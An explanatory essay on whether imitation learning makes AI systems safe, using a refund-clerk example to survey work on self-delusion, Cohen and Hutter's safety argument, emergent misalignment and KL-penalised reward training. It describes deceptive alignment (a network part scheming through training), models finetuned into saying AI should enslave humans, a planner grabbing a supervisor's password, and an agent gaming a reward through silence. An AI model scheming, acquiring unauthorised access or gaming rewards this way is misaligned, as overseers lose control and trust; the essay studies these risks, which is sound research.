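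Self-delusion differs from compounding error, which shrinks as the clone gets better at predicting the expert. More recordings or a larger network won't remove a self-delusion, but asking the expert during training can. The learner acts first, and the expert, who knows the hidden fact, then shows what they would have done. The learner's own action stays in the history, so over many tasks the learner finds that its past actions are not evidence about the hidden fact. This method resembles DAgger, which Ross and colleagues designed for a different problem.

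In 2021, the researchers considered the problem unsolved for a learner that has only recordings. When the learner makes a different choice from the recorded one, the recording can't show what would have followed. Switching to another recording that contains the learner's choice doesn't help, because the hidden fact may have been different there. The researchers concluded that the learner needs hypotheses about the hidden facts. The problem disappears if the learner can observe what the clerk knew.

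The shop should also label each decision with who made it. If it adds the clone's payments to the recordings as though the clerk had made them, then retrains on those recordings, the new clone will repeat the old one's errors with more confidence. Ortega and colleagues give the same warning about language models trained on their own output.

### Ortega's theory of universal imitation

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, makes the distinction between choices and evidence the basis of a theory of an ideal imitator. Each hypothesis is a computer program that could produce an entire exchange between the agent and the world, including the moves on both sides. The agent considers all such programs and gives shorter ones more weight at the start, for example 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits. After each response from the world, it updates the weights:

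new weight ∝ old weight × probability the program gave to the response, given the agent's action.

To act, the agent picks a program at random, with probabilities set by the weights, and does what that program would do. Its own actions don't change the weights. The clerk counts as part of the world, so the clerk's handling of a request is evidence. When the agent handles a request, its action is judged against what the world would have done in its place, which at the refund desk means what the clerk would have done.

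Ortega proves that the total expected divergence between the agent's actions and this standard is finite, so large departures can happen only a finite number of times. If a 1,000-bit program describes the world correctly, it starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the agent's predictions can be at most 1,000 bits worse than that program's over all time. Every badly wrong prediction uses up some of those 1,000 bits. When the agent's predictions include the clerk's actions, the same bound limits how wrong it can be about them, and therefore how wrongly it can act.

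This result shows what is possible in principle, since no computer can consider every program. It also gives no date by which the large departures will end, and one of them might be a payment that nobody can recover. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee is more useful on that point because, from the first day, it limits how likely bad events are. But Ortega's agent doesn't need the demonstrator to answer questions, and its hypotheses include any clerk that a program could describe.

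The budget covers the agent's own actions only if what it learns from the clerk's turns carries over to its own. For this, whoever acts next must depend only on what has already happened, and the agent must not be able to tell reliably in advance when its turn is coming. It then has to use the same rule for predicting the clerk as for acting itself. Ortega describes two ways in which this can fail:

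- **Selection bias.** The clerk's turns may be mostly easy cases and the agent's mostly hard ones. A system that watched a thousand small refunds would be poorly prepared if the shop then gave it only the disputed ones.
- **Cues from the interface.** Something may reliably mark the agent's turns, such as a different login screen. The agent can then learn one rule for the clerk's turns and another for its own, and nothing it sees the clerk do will correct the second.

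If the clerk does all the work until Friday and the system does all of it from Monday, the shop comes close to the second kind of failure, because the date alone is enough to tell whose turn it is. According to the theory, a gradual change is better. For a few weeks, the shop could toss a coin for each request to decide whether the clerk or the system handles it, with both using the same screen. The system would then keep getting examples of how the clerk handles the same mixture of cases, including any awkward ones created by the system's own earlier decisions.

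## Whether imitating people makes an AI system safe

A system trained to imitate a refund clerk may pay the wrong customer, but it has no obvious reason to do anything that no clerk would ever do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) extend this reasoning to advanced AI, arguing that a system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Their claim does not rule out lesser harms, such as mistaken refunds.

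### Why a good imitator should be safe

Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator towards behaviour indistinguishable from a person's. Cohen and Hutter therefore think that any account of how such training could end in extinction needs careful support at every step.

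The argument relies on a simple inequality. For any event X,

P(X with the imitator) ≤ P(X with a person) + d,

where d is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any event at all. With perfect imitation, d is zero, and the imitator is exactly as dangerous as a person in its place. If d is 0.01, the imitator could still cause a disaster that no person would cause, with a probability of up to 1%. That would be a tolerable risk of a wrong refund but not of extinction, so the imitation has to be extremely good. It also has to be good in the situations the system meets after takeover, which tests on held-back recordings don't measure.

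### Hidden planners, demons and stories

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which suppose that some part of the imitator ends up with aims of its own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised one concern in 2008. Predicting people well may require choosing what to attend to and which calculations to run. The part of the system that makes these choices would have accurate prediction as its goal, and controlling humanity's resources would help it predict. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. A model in which those choices affect nothing else fits all its experience and is simpler than one in which they also affect the Earth. The imitator needs a lot of information about the Earth to predict people, but to plan changes to the Earth it would also have to link each possible choice to its effects outside the calculation,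 and nothing in training would supply that link.

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system that can simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but point out that a planner needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and that something else has to carry out the plan it returns. If the refund system uses its planner to predict how the clerk would shorten a queue, it may well carry out the resulting plan, but that plan is the clerk's.

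Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more devious possibility in 2019, known as deceptive alignment. Part of the network has its own goal and knows it is in training. It imitates people well so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter give two replies:

- This part has no need to believe in a world that continues after the next training update, because only its effect on the current prediction has ever mattered.
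- Another part of the network must already work out what a person would do, so all the scheming part does during training is approve the answer. A fixed "yes" would do that equally well, and training should gradually wear the scheming part away.

They admit that the second reply isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. The first is also open to doubt. If an imitator is trained on internet text, its training data will include many descriptions of how companies train and release AI systems, so it could form the belief. The dispute is over whether any part of the system would apply that belief to its own choices.

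In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested a strange way that imitation could become unsafe. A predictor that considers every explanation of its data would include one in which intelligent beings elsewhere broadcast the data to whoever might be simulating them. After a long run of accurate predictions, the beings could insert a deliberate error that served their interests. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would first have to pick our world from all the worlds worth influencing. They argue that an explanation that picks from the same worlds directly, without the beings, fits the data equally well and is simpler. Christiano considers his own argument only possibly correct.

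The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator of human text that treats its own output as the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the story until the machine wins. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an accurate imitation of a human author would produce a plan that works only in the story. This argument is convincing if the imitator is no more capable than the human authors, but less convincing if it can combine what thousands of them know.

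### Krueger's imperfect copy of a planner

The AI researcher David Krueger raised the remaining objection in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a system that imitates their decisions well will probably learn something like their planning. It is unlikely to learn exactly the same process, though, and its planning may differ from theirs in some dangerous way, for example by looking much further ahead.

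Suppose the refund clerk plans only to the end of a shift. Getting the supervisor's password would take an hour and then save five minutes a day, so the clerk would never bother. A planner with no time limit would get it, because the time saved would make up for that hour after 12 days. If no such opportunity arose in the recordings, both planners would act the same way throughout, and the recordings would leave unclear how far ahead the clerk plans, much like the ambiguity about goals described earlier.

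Cohen and Hutter interpret the objection as claiming that "achieve this in the best way" is a simpler explanation than "achieve this as a person would". They reply that the explanation must fit all the imitator's data. People clearly fall short of the best plan in nearly every situation, and an explanation in which they plan like humans in most situations but perfectly in a few would be cumbersome. If a small change to the learned planner would make it fit the data better, training will probably make that change.

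This reply works against a planner that the data contradict, but less well against the refund example, where the clerk's limit leaves no trace in the data. A broad enough collection of recordings would include many people passing up slow, profitable schemes, so the danger seems greater for a system that learns from one desk than for one that learns from millions of people. Krueger is unsure how much the problem matters. He allows that errors in copying a planner may be fairly harmless, and that developers could choose kinds of model that are unlikely to learn planning.

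### What people would do with more power

In a 2024 online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's draft, Matthew Barnett disputed the argument's starting point. He wrote that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, which is little evidence about who would want to. He said we have "zero data" on how a person would act with that much power. Barnett also expects imitation to be safe, but only because he doubts it will make AI systems that powerful, and he thinks weakness is a poor guarantee of safety in the long run.

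Vasco Grilo, who had posted the draft, replied that people usually gain power slowly and lose interest in gaining more. He expected a good imitator to do the same, and many imitators to limit one another. Grilo thought very few people would want 10 trillion dollars without broad consent from others. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than one in ten would. Neither had evidence beyond intuition, though both thought most people would not want humanity to die out.

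Another participant, Geoffrey Miller, objected that some people want mass death, and that somebody could train a system to imitate them. Grilo answered that such groups probably couldn't afford the most powerful models. But rare motives could also matter in a system that imitates everybody. If one demonstrator in 100,000 would do something terrible given the means, and a million copies of the system each imitate a random demonstrator, about ten copies would try, though the others might stop them.

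The two sides largely agree about an imitator with ordinary abilities in familiar situations. They disagree about whether the imitation stays accurate in unfamiliar ones, and whether much greater ability would change how a person, or a copy of one, behaves. Recordings can help a little with the second question. For example, recordings of a clerk before and after promotion to supervisor show what one person did with slightly more power, though no recording can show what someone did with power over everyone.

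### Faults the demonstrators already have

Perfect imitation can cause problems of a more ordinary kind. If the clerk skips the receipt check when the queue is long, the clone will too. The clerk may skip it only for customers they recognise, and the clone would then copy the shortcut without the knowledge that made it safe. If clerks routinely borrow each other's logins, the system will learn that as part of the job, and a shop that never wrote down its rules may not notice.

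Learning from several clerks removes some of these faults. Suppose three clerks each make the wrong decision on 10% of requests, and their mistakes are independent. A system that takes the majority's decision is wrong on only 2.8%. But following the majority can make a shared bias worse. Suppose the clerks refuse 60% of doubtful requests from young customers and 40% of equally doubtful ones from older customers. A clone that copies these proportions is as unfair as the clerks, while one that always takes the most common action refuses every doubtful request from young customers and none from older ones.

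A shop can look for faults like these if it knows roughly where they are. Finding them would be much harder if learning one bad habit changed the system's behaviour in unrelated situations, which can happen in language models.

### When a narrow fault spreads

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on a small dataset of 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code. The original model never gave harmful answers to these questions.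 With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful answers after finetuning was about 50%. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

The same insecure code did not have a similar effect when users in the training examples asked for it, for instance to teach a class, so its content doesn't fully explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the examples matters. A programmer who quietly gives flawed code to someone asking for help seems malicious, unlike one who supplies it for a lesson.

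This bears on Cohen and Hutter's argument because finetuning on examples is a form of imitation. The examples don't mention enslaving anyone, so the model may have imitated badly outside the situations it learned from, or it may have imitated well by inferring what else a malicious programmer would say. Neither possibility is reassuring, though Cohen and Hutter have in mind a far better imitator with much broader data. The effect doesn't depend on training the model as an assistant, since Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that had received no such training.

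For a workplace, ordinary mistakes matter more than sabotage. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Models trained on mildly wrong mathematics answers gave misaligned replies to 4% of unrelated questions, while those trained on the most absurd answers did so for more than 60%. The models gave wrong answers in the style they had learned, but still favoured the right ones in multiple-choice tests. The researchers think this conflict causes the misalignment.

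They then taught models single false facts, using either instructions to assert the fact or descriptions of a world in which it was true. The descriptions did less damage for 11 of the 12 facts. An automatic safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of either kind of data, so it gave no warning of this damage.

A similar conflict could arise when a clerk skips a receipt check. A system that has learned from general text that clerks should check receipts might treat this as knowing misconduct. If the clerk says aloud, "I've known him for years", the reason for skipping the check is clear, and the recording may do less harm. Nobody has tested this on recordings of real clerks.

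### Disputed causes and partial remedies

Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that traced the misbehaviour to a single direction in a model's internal activity, and removing that direction restored good behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that this doesn't always work when the direction was learned from different training data. A model trained on bad medical advice misbehaved more after they removed the direction learned from insecure code.

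They found that the spread depends on how close a new question is to the training examples in the original model's representations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closeness and misbehaviour had an average rank correlation of 0.73. Changing only the format of the examples, such as rewriting advice as code, cut the effect by about half on average. By this account, a system that learned a clerk's bad habits would first apply them to similar decisions about customers, and training on a log of clicks might affect its conversation less than training on a transcript would.

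The measurements are unreliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct its models' behaviour almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that lost ability can look like changed behaviour on the usual tests, and that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour can misbehave in quite different ways.

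Real recordings mix good examples with bad ones, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this can hide the problem. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled the code examples. Some misbehaviour remained even with only 5% insecure code, and training on up to 10,000 good examples afterwards didn't reliably remove it. If clerks cut corners only during the Christmas rush, a system that learned from them might pass every test in a quiet week and misbehave in December.

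*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls a different approach the leading defence. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model connects the behaviour with the instruction, and they leave the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), telling the model that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the spread of bad behaviour to other topics in tests on several datasets, though the models kept the narrow bad habit. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction can later trigger the bad behaviour, as can harmless instructions with a similar form. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the lesson to an earlier stage of training, which in one case cut misbehaviour outside the training topic from 41% to 17%.

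*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) instead adjusts a trained model's internal activity towards honesty. This cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

These findings apply only partly to recordings of people. Most of the studies used text written by AI models, and often every example was bad in the same way. Betley and colleagues mention one study that used incorrect answers written by people. Broad misbehaviour appeared there too, but mostly in models that had also become incoherent, so some of the effect may have been lost ability. The risk is most relevant when a company finetunes a language model on its recordings. A written skill for the refund desk can't cause this kind of training damage because it doesn't change the underlying model, although it can still include an instruction to skip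 the receipt. The evidence is strong enough to justify a shop labelling known bad decisions and testing the system under the conditions in which they occurred, but not to predict how often the system would misbehave.

### Adding a reward

Even without these faults, a shop may want a system that does better than its clerks. Taking the majority's decision removes some mistakes but doesn't produce a method that no clerk uses. Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), argues that imitation also can't copy the way people keep learning for months. A person's brain changes during that time, while a trained imitator's internal settings stay fixed.

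Byrnes imagines giving linear algebra textbooks, as input, to a language model whose training data contained no linear algebra. He predicts that the model could not build on them, however many notes it wrote to itself, because it would have to make sense of the notes from scratch each time. Others in the discussion reply that a model could learn to write notes that it can quickly absorb. Nobody has run the experiment, and achievements by systems that also learned from rewards don't settle what imitation alone can do.

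If Byrnes is right, developers who want a system that keeps improving must add some other kind of learning, but Cohen and Hutter's argument covers only imitation. The two contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term and learn to be as competent as possible, and they consider such agents an extinction risk. A reward-trained agent can predict accurately what a person would do and still do something else, because it chooses its actions based on reward.

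Suppose the shop starts with a cloned clerk and adds a reward for every request closed. The fastest way to close requests is to pay everyone. To prevent this, developers commonly penalise the new policy, π, for moving away from the imitator, β, which they call the base policy. The penalty for one decision is the KL divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ_a π(a) × ln[π(a)/β(a)].

If the imitator pays without a receipt once in 1,000 times, a policy that always does so incurs a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the imitator never does so, the penalty is infinite.

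*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this protection can fail when the base policy only predicts what a trusted person would do, because a new policy can stay close to the prediction without staying close to the person. Suppose the real clerk never pays without a receipt, but the imitator can't be sure of that and gives such a payment a probability of 0.001. A new policy that pays without a receipt equally often has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the clerk.

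The problem gets worse over a long series of decisions. An imitator might give a weight of 0.001 to the hypothesis that the clerk pays everyone after a power cut. Recordings without a power cut can't change that weight. If the power then fails and the reward-trained system starts paying everyone, the imitator must give the whole series of payments a probability of at least 0.001. The total penalty therefore can't exceed 6.9 nats, which over 10,000 requests averages less than 0.001 nats each. The imitator also updates on the system's payments as if the clerk had made them, so it soon assigns a high probability to more of them. This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, and the reward now gives the system an incentive to exploit it.

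Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal imitator that considers every computer program and favours short ones. After any simple event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward at a small total penalty. More data helps very little, because simple new events keep happening. Measuring distance by the total difference in probabilities, instead of KL divergence, would be worse, because the only actions that then become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the base policy copies the person perfectly.

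### The silent teacher

No real system is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. A reward-trained agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent got more reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be more positive. Mixtral was also the base policy, from which the agent could diverge by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

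With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply was scored as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum reward. Empty turns were also short, so more of them fit. The first few silences used most of the allowance. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing used almost none of it. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less consistently. When another AI model compared the conversations, it chose plain Mixtral's teacher over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

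A budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to always do something that the base policy would do in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one real conversation in 22,000. If they are right, the agent had moved further from real teachers than from the model of them. Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect, and the share of empty turns was higher with 20 nats.

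This experiment was small, and its result, a sulking teacher, was not catastrophic. The experiment also didn't test whether the policies with the highest rewards tend to be simple, since silence was simple for other reasons. But it shows that a reward can turn an unlikely, simple pattern in an imitator into settled behaviour while the policy stays within the permitted distance of the imitator.

Cohen and colleagues propose using the conservative imitator described earlier, which asks for help when its hypotheses disagree, as the base policy. As long as the true description of the clerk is among its plausible hypotheses, it gives no action a higher probability than the clerk would, so

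KL(π‖conservative imitator) ≥ KL(π‖clerk).

Limiting the left-hand side therefore also limits how far the system can move from the real clerk. If the clerk would never pay everyone after a power cut, the conservative imitator assigns that action zero probability, so the penalty for taking it is infinite and no reward can offset it.

This proposal is still theoretical, because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic set of hypotheses. A vote among several models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since all the models might fail to account for the same possibility. The system would also perform somewhat worse, because the rule that prevents it from doing what the clerk would never do also excludes good ideas that wouldn't occur to any clerk.
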